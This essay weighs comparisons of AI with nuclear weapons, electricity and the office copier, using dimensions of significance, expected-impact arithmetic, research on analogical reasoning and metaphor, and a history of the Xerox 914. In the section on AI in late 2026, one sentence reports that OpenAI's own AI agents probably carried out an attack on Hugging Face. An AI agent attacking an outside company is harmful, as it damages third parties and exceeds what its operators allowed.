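# Comparing AI with nuclear weapons and office copiers: how to judge the significance of a technology

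## What the comparisons claim

People often judge how much artificial intelligence (AI) will matter by comparing it to a technology they already know. Those who compare it to nuclear weapons expect AI to affect whether humanity survives, and will probably want states to handle it as they handle questions of war. Those who compare it to electricity expect AI to reach almost every line of work and raise output a great deal, but over decades, as firms reorganize their work around it. If AI is more like an office copier, most workers will use it daily and many dull tasks will take less time, but economic growth and the balance of power will stay roughly the same.

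A forecaster can combine these comparisons. AI could spread at the pace of electricity while carrying a small chance of catastrophe, so evidence for one comparison does not necessarily count against the others.

### Who draws which comparison

The comparison with electricity has the most explicit advocates. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI as a "normal" technology, alongside electricity and the internet. A normal technology can still have large effects. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that improves for decades and that prompts further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too, because inventing new methods, building products on them and adopting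 those products each happen on a separate timescale.

Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification "a good choice" of precedent because studying it helped economists understand why the benefits of information technology came so late. He would give equal weight to some less convenient history: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and the computer-led boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls AI "probably as big a revolution as the industrial revolution" in his interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, but expects bottlenecks such as clinical trials to hold growth well below Silicon Valley's predictions.

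One can accept electricity as a guide to AI's reach but reject it as a guide to AI's speed. Andrew McAfee, a researcher on technology and business, expects generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to act faster than steam or electrification did, because it spreads over the internet and is easy to use. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him and disagrees in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias. "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, not OpenAI's models.

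Critics of the nuclear comparison describe it more often than they quote anyone making it. Amar Bhide (2024) writes against experts who put AI's risks on a par with "nuclear annihilation", and thinks the technology has more in common with telephony or vaccines. The novelist Neal Stephenson does draw a nuclear comparison himself, but his point is about public perception and would hold even if AI turned out to be harmless. According to Ingram's *Is AI like the slide rule*, Stephenson compares AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, because the bomb took ordinary people by surprise and then made them overlook X-rays and cancer treatment.

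The copier is a benchmark for the low end of the range, not a position held by any particular forecaster. The nearest recorded comparison is Krugman's June 1998 prediction in the magazine *The Red Herring* that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's" (reprinted by Econlib, 2014). He later told the fact-checking site Snopes that he had been wrong and must have written it in a hurry.

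BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends half of Krugman's forecast. He was wrong to doubt that people would have much to say to one another online. But Skanda Amarnath, then head of research at the group Employ America, points out that productivity growth was substantially weaker in the internet age, and argues that what people take for a large economic effect is really a social one. This is a fair defence on measured productivity, though slow growth alone cannot show that the internet contributed little, because growth might have been even slower without it. The disagreement persists mainly because "impact" can mean several things.

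### Significance and its four dimensions

The significance of a technology is how much it changes the course of society, for good or ill, compared with a world without it. Significance has four dimensions.

Breadth is the number of activities a technology affects. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts better bread ovens, which help bakers, with steam power, which was used in one industry after another. Depth is how much each of those activities changes. Explosives are an extreme case. By 1945 a single bomb could destroy a city, whereas in 1940, as Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT.

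The tail is how extreme the unlikely outcomes are. For nuclear weapons it is enormous. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a war with thousands of warheads would kill hundreds of millions of people and destroy entire economies. The same article flatly denies that AI poses a threat of this kind. Permanence is how long the change lasts. Society can drop some technologies within a generation and hardly notice, while others leave knowledge, habits or damage that nobody can undo.

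The placings in this table are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably move some of them.

| | Breadth | Depth | Tail | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Narrow: war and deterrence | Extreme: one bomb can destroy a city | Extreme: hundreds of millions dead in a large war | High: states can dismantle warheads, but the knowledge stays |
| Electricity | Very wide: homes, factories, communications | Large: people reorganised work and daily life around it | Moderate: long blackouts, accidents | High: most later technology depends on it |
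| Office copier | Wide, but mostly within paperwork | Small: quicker and cheaper copies | Slight | Low: digital documents have taken over much of the work |

The order of the rows depends on the column. Nuclear weapons rank last by breadth, behind the office copier, but first by tail, far ahead of electricity. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI is "bigger" than the copier and "smaller" than the bomb until one has picked a dimension or a rule for combining them. Some writers do use a single scale, such as Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by social impact on ten levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quibbles with its placing of the Post-it note at 6 and the video recorder at 6.85.

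Nielsen's *How Big Is AI?* also arranges analogies on a single scale, from computer tools at the small end through economic revolutions and biology to religion. He adds the idea that AI might move along the whole scale within one human lifetime. If he is even partly right, two people who disagree about the proper comparison may be talking about AI in different decades.

### Realised and expected impact

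Realised impact is the change that a technology has already brought about. Expected impact takes in what might still happen. To calculate it, one multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected impact = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here each p is the probability of an outcome, each s is its size, and the probabilities sum to 1. If a technology has a 90% chance of an effect of size 10 and a 10% chance of an effect of size 1,000, its expected impact is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 9 + 100 = 109. A forecaster who predicts "about 10" will be right nine times out of ten but will leave out more than nine-tenths of the expected impact.

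The realised and expected effects of nuclear weapons differ greatly. The United States used them in war twice, both times in August 1945, and no one has done so since. A nuclear war that would kill hundreds of millions has not happened. Counting only the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki gives the correct toll of their use in war, but leaves out most of the reason governments fear them. The difference is small for the copier, because copiers could not plausibly wreck or save civilisation.

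Even economic forecasts for AI vary widely. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published scenarios in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, as the economist Diane Coyle reports in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). If growth without AI would be 2% a year, then after ten years output would exceed the no-AI path by about 5% of today's output in the modest scenario, 47% in the middle one and 297% in the extreme one. With invented probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the scenarios contribute roughly 4, 7 and 15 percentage points to the expected impact, or 26 in all. More than half of that total comes from a scenario with a one-in-twenty chance. Other probabilities would give a different total, and no one knows the right ones, but the exercise shows why people who agree about the most likely future can disagree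 sharply about how much AI matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to the electricity camp, say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median can be accurate and give no information about how bad or good the extremes are, so anyone worried about extreme outcomes needs a separate argument from them about whether those outcomes are possible. They do offer one, which is that "superintelligent" AI, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. Their disagreement with the nuclear camp depends much more on that argument than on how fast offices adopt chatbots.

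The size of a technology's impact is separate from whether that impact is good. Every s in the formula is a magnitude, so harms count as positive numbers. A technology with even odds of a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 1,000 has an expected impact of 1,000. If harms counted as negative, it would score zero, the same as a technology that did nothing. The net figure is useful for deciding whether to build a technology, but not for judging how much attention it deserves. Benefits and harms can also occur together. Anthropic's scenario of 15.4% growth includes 12% unemployment, and 18% among workers in "cognitive" jobs.

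Similarly, "transformative AI" means AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022) stresses that this definition depends on AI's impact, not on any particular capability. The article says the results could range from a flourishing future to the destruction of humanity. It also cites a numerical threshold from the researcher Ajeya Cotra of 20% to 30% annual growth in world output, which is higher than even Anthropic's "extreme" rate.

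### Reasoning from one technology to another

*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) defines an analogy as a comparison of the apparent similarity between two objects or systems of objects. The source is the familiar case, such as electricity, and the target is the unfamiliar one, here AI. Someone reasoning by analogy applies something known about the source to the target, arguing, for example, that companies will take decades to reorganise around AI because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

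The choice of a word can also imply a claim about a technology. Deccan Herald's *AI's advances will echo the internet, not the steam engine* notes that during the Gulf War the phrase "smart weapons" suggested a bloodless precision that the weapons did not have. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the vocabulary around AI misdirects public concern in a similar way. His example is President Trump, who in September 2026 urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead and described its development as a race with one winner.

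A counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology, including whatever people would have used instead. Without copiers, offices would have kept using carbon paper and typists, so the copier's significance is how much it improved on those methods, not the full value of every copied page. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention or improvement. Although a laboratory can improve a model overnight, a hospital that wants to use it still has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

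A reference class is the set of past cases used to find a base rate, which is how often something happened in cases of that kind. The choice of class can greatly affect the conclusion. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from another Washington think tank, observes that two centuries of technological advance passed without widespread job losses or social collapse. It concedes that this record would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike any earlier technology, but argues that it is not. The class of general-purpose technologies is itself varied. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) places AI in it alongside electricity, the internet and lean production, a method of running factories.

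### AI systems in late 2026

AI is changing quickly, so these analogies need a description of what it can do now. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI systems can partly or entirely do data analysis, customer service, translation, software development, document review and forecasting. A Reuters Breakingviews column, which the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος ran as *Τα καλά, τα κακά και τα άσχημα της οικονομικής επίδρασης της AI* (2026), reports that the best models' results on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how far AI can stand in for remote workers, quadrupled in eight months, though they may still be low. AI systems can also do damage. OpenAI found in July 2026 that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts the grander forecasts,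 grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that the laboratories may be producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

Realised impact lags well behind. The Breakingviews column cites a review of the American evidence in which most datasets show little sign of lost jobs or lower pay across the economy. The effects so far are reshuffled tasks and productivity gains inside firms. The column attributes this partly to AI doing best where success is easy to define, as in chess, whereas most paid work mixes many tasks and needs a person to check the result. These labour figures fit the comparison with copiers, but they also fit the comparison with electricity, which would lead us to expect the same figures this early.

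## How an argument by analogy works

Today's labour figures fit both the copier and electricity, so anyone with a view on AI's next twenty years has to reason from the older technologies themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such an argument, which comes to this:

1. The source and the target share certain known features.
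2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target probably has that feature too, or one like it.

An argument by analogy can have true premises and still lead to a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. Earth supports life, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that the other planets do too, but nobody has yet confirmed life on any of them.

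The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of the argument. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of the source's features that the target may or may not share. The feature in the conclusion always starts out in the neutral analogy, because we wouldn't need the argument if we already knew whether the target had that feature.

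AI and the office copier both save time on documents, which belongs to the positive analogy. A copier can only reproduce a page that somebody has already written, while an AI system can write a new one, and that difference belongs to the negative analogy. Whether AI will have changed much outside the office by 2040 belongs to the neutral analogy. Someone who says "AI is the new copier" is making a claim about AI's effects outside the office, and the fact that both technologies save time on documents gives little support for that claim on its own.

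### Why similarities are not enough

John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why that exception matters more than the rule. He pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is the same length as", said of line segments. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and so on. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good analogies from bad ones, or even a plausible candidate.

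In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. The known similarities must be causally connected, within the source, to the feature that the argument carries over. Electricity and AI both attracted excited newspaper coverage, but the coverage did not delay the gains from electric motors, so this similarity is no reason to expect the gains from AI to be delayed.

Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no mechanism linking the twelve properties to attraction by metal points. But Franklin could test his guess, and he proposed doing so: "Let the experiment be made."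 A forecaster writing about the economy of 2040 has no such test and so must rely much more on knowing the cause.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for links other than causal ones. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The argument fails if there is a critical disanalogy, which is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion.

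One of the encyclopedia's examples from geometry shows how the test works. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, it is more useful to look at why the result holds for rectangles than to count the similarities between rectangles and boxes. If a rectangle's sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and the product ab is largest when the two are equal. For a box with edges a, b and c, the surface area fixes the sum ab + bc + ca, and the product of those three terms is (abc)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the cube has the largest volume. The same reasoning applies despite the extra dimension.

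In the structure-mapping theory of Dedre Gentner, a cognitive scientist, a good analogy matches whole systems of connected relations, such as "this caused that, which prevented the other", and isolated features count for less. This explains why "firms had to rebuild before they could gain" is a more useful point of comparison than "both run on wires". But a close structural match can still mislead, and a difference between source and target can strengthen the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, but cold is an obstacle to life, so the ancient planet is the better candidate.

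How good an analogy has to be also depends on its purpose. Darwin told a correspondent that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree" probable, which was enough to justify checking it against the facts. Similarly, an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can be weak and still justify asking governments to investigate the danger. An analogy has to be much stronger to support a confident forecast that AI's gains will take decades.

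### Electricity's delay, worked through

The most influential analogy in the economics of AI is probably the argument that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electricity did. It starts from a real gap of roughly forty years between the first public power stations in the early 1880s and the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s.

The positive analogy people usually cite is that both are general-purpose technologies. This is too vague to support the conclusion, because the delay came from particular obstacles, not from wide usefulness itself. The table lists four of these obstacles, with rough judgements in the last column of whether AI faces the same ones.

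| Cause of electricity's delay | Nearest counterpart for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners kept steam engines that still worked | Firms keep old software and records | Partly: AI can often run alongside them |
| Factories built around a central drive shaft needed a new layout | Firms must change procedures and decide who answers for errors | Mostly |
| Utilities had to build power stations and lines | Companies must build data centres, but users already have computers and internet access | Weakly, for most users |
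| Managers and engineers had to learn what electric motors made possible | Staff must learn which tasks to hand over | Mostly, though AI can help teach them |

McAfee in effect disputes the third row when he points out that generative AI spreads over the internet. If he is right and that obstacle is gone, how much shorter should we expect the delay to be?

We can't answer this from the forty-year total alone, because the obstacles could have come one after another or all at once. In one invented example, building the supply took 15 years, replacing old equipment then took 10, and redesigning factories and learning to run them took another 15. Without the first step, the total falls from 40 years to 25. In a second invented example, all three began together and took 20, 25 and 40 years respectively. Removing the supply problem then saves no time, because redesign still takes 40 years. Both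 examples fit the same history, but they give forecasts for AI that are 15 years apart.

AI also has features with no counterpart in the source. An AI system can write some of the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not redraw the plan of a factory. If that halved the time for redesign and learning, the first version would give 17.5 years and the second 25, since replacing old equipment would then be the slowest step. Another difference could lengthen the delay. A motor that fails usually stops, which everyone can see, but an AI system can produce a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so firms have to pay people to check its work or find some other safeguard.

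The analogy with electricity still supports the claim that there will be some delay, at least where firms have to reorganise before they gain much, so it is decent evidence against expecting an immediate boom across the economy. It gives much weaker support for a delay of decades, because that depends on how long each obstacle lasts for AI, which we cannot learn from the history of electricity.

### Which past case comes to mind

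All this assumes that somebody has picked a sensible source. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which people often failed to recall a useful earlier case stored in their memory. When they did recall a case, it tended to share surface features with the new problem rather than its underlying structure. These findings may not hold everywhere, since other researchers later disputed them.

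Irrelevant details could steer serious decisions. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich studied this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), using a made-up international conflict and two historical cases, Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and the American war in Vietnam. Resemblances that had no bearing on the merits of the decision could bring one case or the other to mind and change what people recommended. AI has many surface features of this sort. A chatbot inside a word processor looks like office equipment, and a secretive laboratory racing a foreign rival looks like the Manhattan Project, but neither resemblance helps much in predicting what the technology will do.

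Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak studied how people use a source once they have one. In 1991, American supporters of war with Iraq compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. In the two days after the fighting began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 psychology students to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to fill in the other roles (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992).

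The analogy has more than one correct solution. President Bush could be Franklin Roosevelt, which makes the United States of 1991 correspond to the United States of the 1940s. He could also be Churchill, in which case it corresponds to Britain. Many of the students knew too little about the war to answer in full, and the main analysis covered only 42 of them. Of these, 34 (81%) gave one of the two consistent answers. Roosevelt and the United States was the answer of 21 students, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain.

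In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but stressing different people and countries. Fifty students gave a single clear match for both Bush and the United States, and 88% of those pairs were consistent. Which pair they chose depended heavily on which history they had read. After a history that stressed Roosevelt and America, 11 students chose that pair and one chose Churchill and Britain. After a history that stressed Churchill and Britain, 11 chose that pair and two chose Roosevelt and America.

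The samples are small, and the experiments measured how students filled in an analogy, not whether it made them favour war. Still, the second result should worry anyone who argues from the history of technology. A writer can describe electricity truthfully and still determine how readers compare it with AI by choosing which facts to include. In a story about factories, AI models correspond to motors, and firms have to rebuild around them. In a story about electric light in the home, the chatbot corresponds to the bulb, and the customer benefits on the first evening. Both stories are accurate, but the first implies that AI will take longer to bring benefits.

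Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it was barely an exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy". In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions on Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that officials used past cases to work out what was at stake and which policies might succeed, as well as to defend decisions in public. His argument counters the objection that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the 1965 debate inside Lyndon Johnson's administration as a dispute over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. Both analogies offered a reason to fight, but Korea also offered a reason to keep the fighting limited, because American forces there had advanced north and met a Chinese army.

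### Structured analogies as a forecasting method

If people choose and fill in analogies this loosely, a fixed procedure might help. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed one called structured analogies. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the present case, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator, not the expert, then turns these answers into a forecast, which makes it harder for experts to explain away a precedent they dislike.

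In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts relying on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

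The rise from 32% to 46% is a real improvement, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because people who know several relevant cases, one of them at first hand, may simply be better informed. It does not prove that a second analogy would raise everybody's accuracy. Forecasting a conflict is also easier than forecasting AI in one important respect, because the administrator can list the possible decisions in advance. With AI, people disagree about which outcomes belong on the list.

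An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for a procedure. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports on a related study of unaided experts, whose 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and whose 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. These results suggest giving little credit to an expert merely for being certain that AI is "just like" something else, though the samples are too small to show that doubt makes people accurate.

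### Metaphors for AI and what they do to opinion

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an optimisation process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for, or what side effects it has. "The new electricity" and "nuclear weapons" both concern use, but the first draws policymakers' attention to industry and inequality, while the second draws it to arms races and the spread of the technology to other states. The copier is not on the list, and the closest entry is probably "IT technology", which Maas links with business as usual.

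His review traces the influence of metaphors through five stages, from invention and academic research to political agenda-setting, policymaking and court decisions. For example, the American armed forces treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war beside land, sea, air and space, and this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In American law, a chatbot that counts as a kind of search engine might share the protection that online services have from liability for other people's content, but the company behind it could be liable for its answers if the chatbot counts as their author.

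Metaphors rarely settle a matter alone, though. Maas cites a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky on how people respond to crime. People who read that crime was a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while people who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. But a majority of both groups preferred law and order, and the majority was only smaller in the virus group.

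Experiments on how people respond to portrayals of AI have had mixed results. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people gave the same result.

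Subtler wording seems to have much less effect on opinion. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed a final sample of 815 Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, either with human-like wording ("how they think") or without it ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording had little or no effect on views about job losses, human control, safety testing or AI's overall impact.

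The fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of severe danger, and their views shifted substantially. The articles compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but they also contained many other warnings, so the experiment can't show that the comparison caused the shift. Together, the studies by Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues suggest that an explicit message about AI can change what people believe immediately after they read or watch it, while replacing a few verbs has little effect. Neither experiment tested the electricity comparison against the nuclear one or measured the effect of years of repetition.

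People outside AI research already have their own metaphors for AI by the time a columnist tells them it is the new electricity. *From tools to thieves* (2025) draws on metaphors collected from a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

### Rules for drawing a comparison

Some writers would rather avoid comparisons altogether. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) calls modern AI a fundamentally new concept and warns against articles claiming that it is "just like X". It gives the good example of "computer", which was once a job title. Electronic computers eliminated that job, but this was a tiny fraction of their influence on work, so the most obvious comparison, between the machine and the clerk it replaced, would have missed nearly all of that influence.

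Refusing to compare is also risky, because a forecaster without precedents has only intuition left, and the unaided experts did badly. A precedent can also be useful without being closely similar. Hatz (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that a nuclear policy can be instructive precisely because it would fail for AI. The evidence above supports some fairly simple habits for making predictions.

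1. Turn the comparison into a claim that could be false. "AI is like electricity" cannot fail. "AI will not noticeably raise American productivity growth before 2035, because firms must reorganise first" can.
2. Find the cause in the source before looking for it in the target. If nobody knows why the source turned out as it did, lower the confidence of the forecast.
3. Use several sources, and choose them before checking whether they suit the conclusion. Steam, electricity and computers all spread slowly, but three slow cases make a poor base rate if somebody picked them for being slow.
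4. Write down the disanalogies, with the direction in which each one pushes. For electricity and AI, existing internet connections point to a shorter delay and the need to check answers points to a longer one.
5. Ask someone who prefers a different comparison to describe the same source. If a second accurate account of electrification leads to a different forecast, the first forecast depended on the choice of story.
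6. Claim no more than the link supports. A forecaster who has shown only that firms will need time to reorganise can predict a delay, but should give a wide range for its length.

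## The office copier: used everywhere, modest in effect

By the usual signs, the office copier was one of the great inventions of the twentieth century, though anyone who calls AI "the new copier" assumes that the copier had little effect. According to Alward's *Photocopying invented* (2022), only television was adopted as quickly, and almost every business, library and office soon wanted a copier. Sales were far higher than market researchers expected. If the copier still mattered much less than electricity, then fast adoption, wide use and unexpectedly high sales are weak evidence of AI's significance.

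### Copying before the Xerox machine

Offices could make copies long before the photocopier. In 1780, James Watt built a press that squeezed ink from a fresh letter into a damp sheet. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Making Copies*, such presses were standard office equipment for nearly a century and a half, until typewriters and carbon paper replaced them.

The mimeograph, a stencil duplicator, went on sale in 1887. It sold slowly at first because businessmen saw no use for extra copies, but by 1940 American offices had almost half a million of the machines. These figures come from survival8's *The Fast and Incredible Rise of Xerox* (2023), which reprints a history John Brooks wrote for the *New Yorker* in the 1960s.

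None of these methods was much good for making a single copy of a finished page. Carbon paper copied only what the typist was typing. Mimeographs and offset presses needed a specially prepared master page, so they were worth the trouble only for runs of more than about ten or twenty. Photographic copies cost too much for everyday letters. In the 1950s several firms sold machines that could copy a finished page for a few cents, but these needed treated paper, and the copies tended to smell, curl or darken.

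### Carlson's invention and the companies that refused it

Chester Carlson had a degree in physics and worked in the New York patent department of an electronics manufacturer. He studied law at night, and got writer's cramp from copying out library books he couldn't afford to buy. In 1937 he applied for a patent on a new way to copy, and on 22 October 1938 he and his assistant Otto Kornei used it to make the first copy in a rented back room in Queens.

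The process, later known as xerography, relies on a material that conducts electricity only when light falls on it. The machine gives a surface coated with this material a static charge in the dark and then projects the page onto it. Light from the white areas of the page drains the charge, so only the areas where the text falls stay charged. Powder sticks to those areas, and the machine transfers it to ordinary paper and fixes it with heat.

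Carlson offered the idea to more than twenty companies, including IBM, General Electric and Kodak, and met what he called "an enthusiastic lack of interest". The Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit laboratory, took it up in 1944. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later became Xerox, bought a licence in 1947. Its first copier, in 1949, needed some four dozen manual steps, and every early tester sent it back. By 1960 Haloid had spent about $75 million on research, roughly twice what its regular business earned over the same period.

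The machine that worked was the 914, which weighed about 650 pounds and could copy pages up to 9 by 14 inches. Haloid announced it in September 1959 and shipped the first one in March 1960. Before the launch, Haloid had looked for a larger partner, and IBM asked the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to study the market. The firm's report concluded that the 914 "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market", and IBM turned Haloid down. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002), which quotes this conclusion, cites the report as a 1959 document, while Mehta's *The office copier turns 50!* dates it to 1958.

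Alward says IBM believed the market would take no more than 5,000 machines. That figure may not come from the consultants' report, but it fits the recollection of Dessauer (1971), Haloid's head of research, who writes in *My Years with Xerox* that surveys by several large firms predicted "only a few thousand sales". Xerox sold more than 200,000 of the 914 before retiring it, more than forty times the figure Alward attributes to IBM.

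### Why the forecast was so low

Mehta blames the consultants' choice of interviewees. They talked to mailroom managers (and, according to CNNMoney, executives), who could think of few uses for an automatic copier. They didn't ask the secretaries, who became its main users. A secretary who made a typing error on a page with nine carbons had to correct all ten sheets, so she had a much better idea of what a clean copy was worth.

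Chesbrough and Rosenbloom put more weight on price. A typical office copier of the time sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day. The 914 cost about $2,000 to build, and its running cost per copy was no lower. The consultants assumed that Haloid would sell the machine outright, as other makers did, and doubted that anyone would pay thousands of dollars to make a few hundred copies a month.

Haloid leased it instead. For $95 a month a customer got the machine, its servicing and 2,000 copies, then paid 4 cents for each further copy, and could cancel at 15 days' notice. An office that made 20 copies a day for 21 working days would make only 420 copies a month, so Haloid would collect just the basic $95 and would need 21 months to recover the $2,000 cost of building the machine, even ignoring repairs. But Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say that users averaged 2,000 copies a day. At that rate an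 office would make 42,000 copies a month and pay $95 + (40,000 × $0.04) = $1,695, and Haloid would recover its $2,000 in under six weeks.

Other accounts put typical use lower. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Photocopier Changed the Way We Worked—and Played*, customers easily made 10,000 copies a month, and some made 100,000. Even at 10,000, the monthly bill is $415 and the machine pays for itself in about five months. The consultants' doubts were reasonable at the volume they assumed, but that volume was far too low.

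Interviews with secretaries would probably have corrected the error only in part, because the secretaries hadn't used a 914 either. Carlson himself had worried that few businesses would ever need even a hundred copies a day. People found new uses once they had the machine, and a survey of existing office work couldn't have counted those. Police departments, for instance, laid a prisoner's wallet and keys on the glass and used the picture as a receipt. The consultants suggested that the lack of a specific purpose might be the 914's "greatest single weakness", but its versatility turned out to be a large part of its appeal.

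### Copies and revenue

The figures below come from Brooks's history, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom and, for the last row, Time's *What Hath XEROX Wrought?*

| Date | Copies made in the United States | Xerox's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950s | 20 million | |
| 1959 | | $33 million |
| 1961 | | $66 million |
| 1963 | | $176 million |
| 1964 | 9.5 billion | |
| 1966 | 14 billion | Over $500 million |
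| 1972 | | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-1970s | 78 billion | $4.05 billion |

The copy counts are rough. *Making Copies* gives the same totals for 1955 and 1964 but applies them to the whole world. Time says that the total of 78 billion was double that of five years earlier, which implies about 39 billion at the start of the decade. Dessauer, however, gives 24 billion for 1971.

The starting figure also makes the growth look larger than it was. Copies rose 700-fold, from 20 million to 14 billion a year, but Brooks leaves out "duplicates", meaning pages from mimeographs and offset presses. The 20 million surely excludes carbon copies too, since it comes to only about 80,000 per working day for the entire country. Some of the later billions therefore replaced pages that offices had been producing in other ways.

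Tenner's *Celebrating 50 Years of the Xerox Machine* quotes *Fortune* magazine's judgement that the 914 was the most successful product ever marketed in America, measured by return on investment. Xerox shares bought at the end of 1959 were worth about 66 times as much by early 1967. But Xerox's sales in 1966 were less than 0.1% of American output, which was around $800 billion.

### Offices, scholars and leaked papers

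There is a serious argument that the copier changed society a great deal, starting with how information moved through organisations. Before the 914, an important letter went from one senior person to the next with a slip recording who had seen it, which Dessauer says could take weeks. With a copier, everyone could have the letter the same day. He also quotes an official at the National Archives who complained that government offices had stopped relying on central files and begun keeping their own. The State Department alone had more than 2,300 sets of files.

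More copies did not always make staff better informed. The Time essay describes a Boston company that wrote "Did you really read this?" on all its copies and asked recipients to return them with an answer. More than half came back marked "no".

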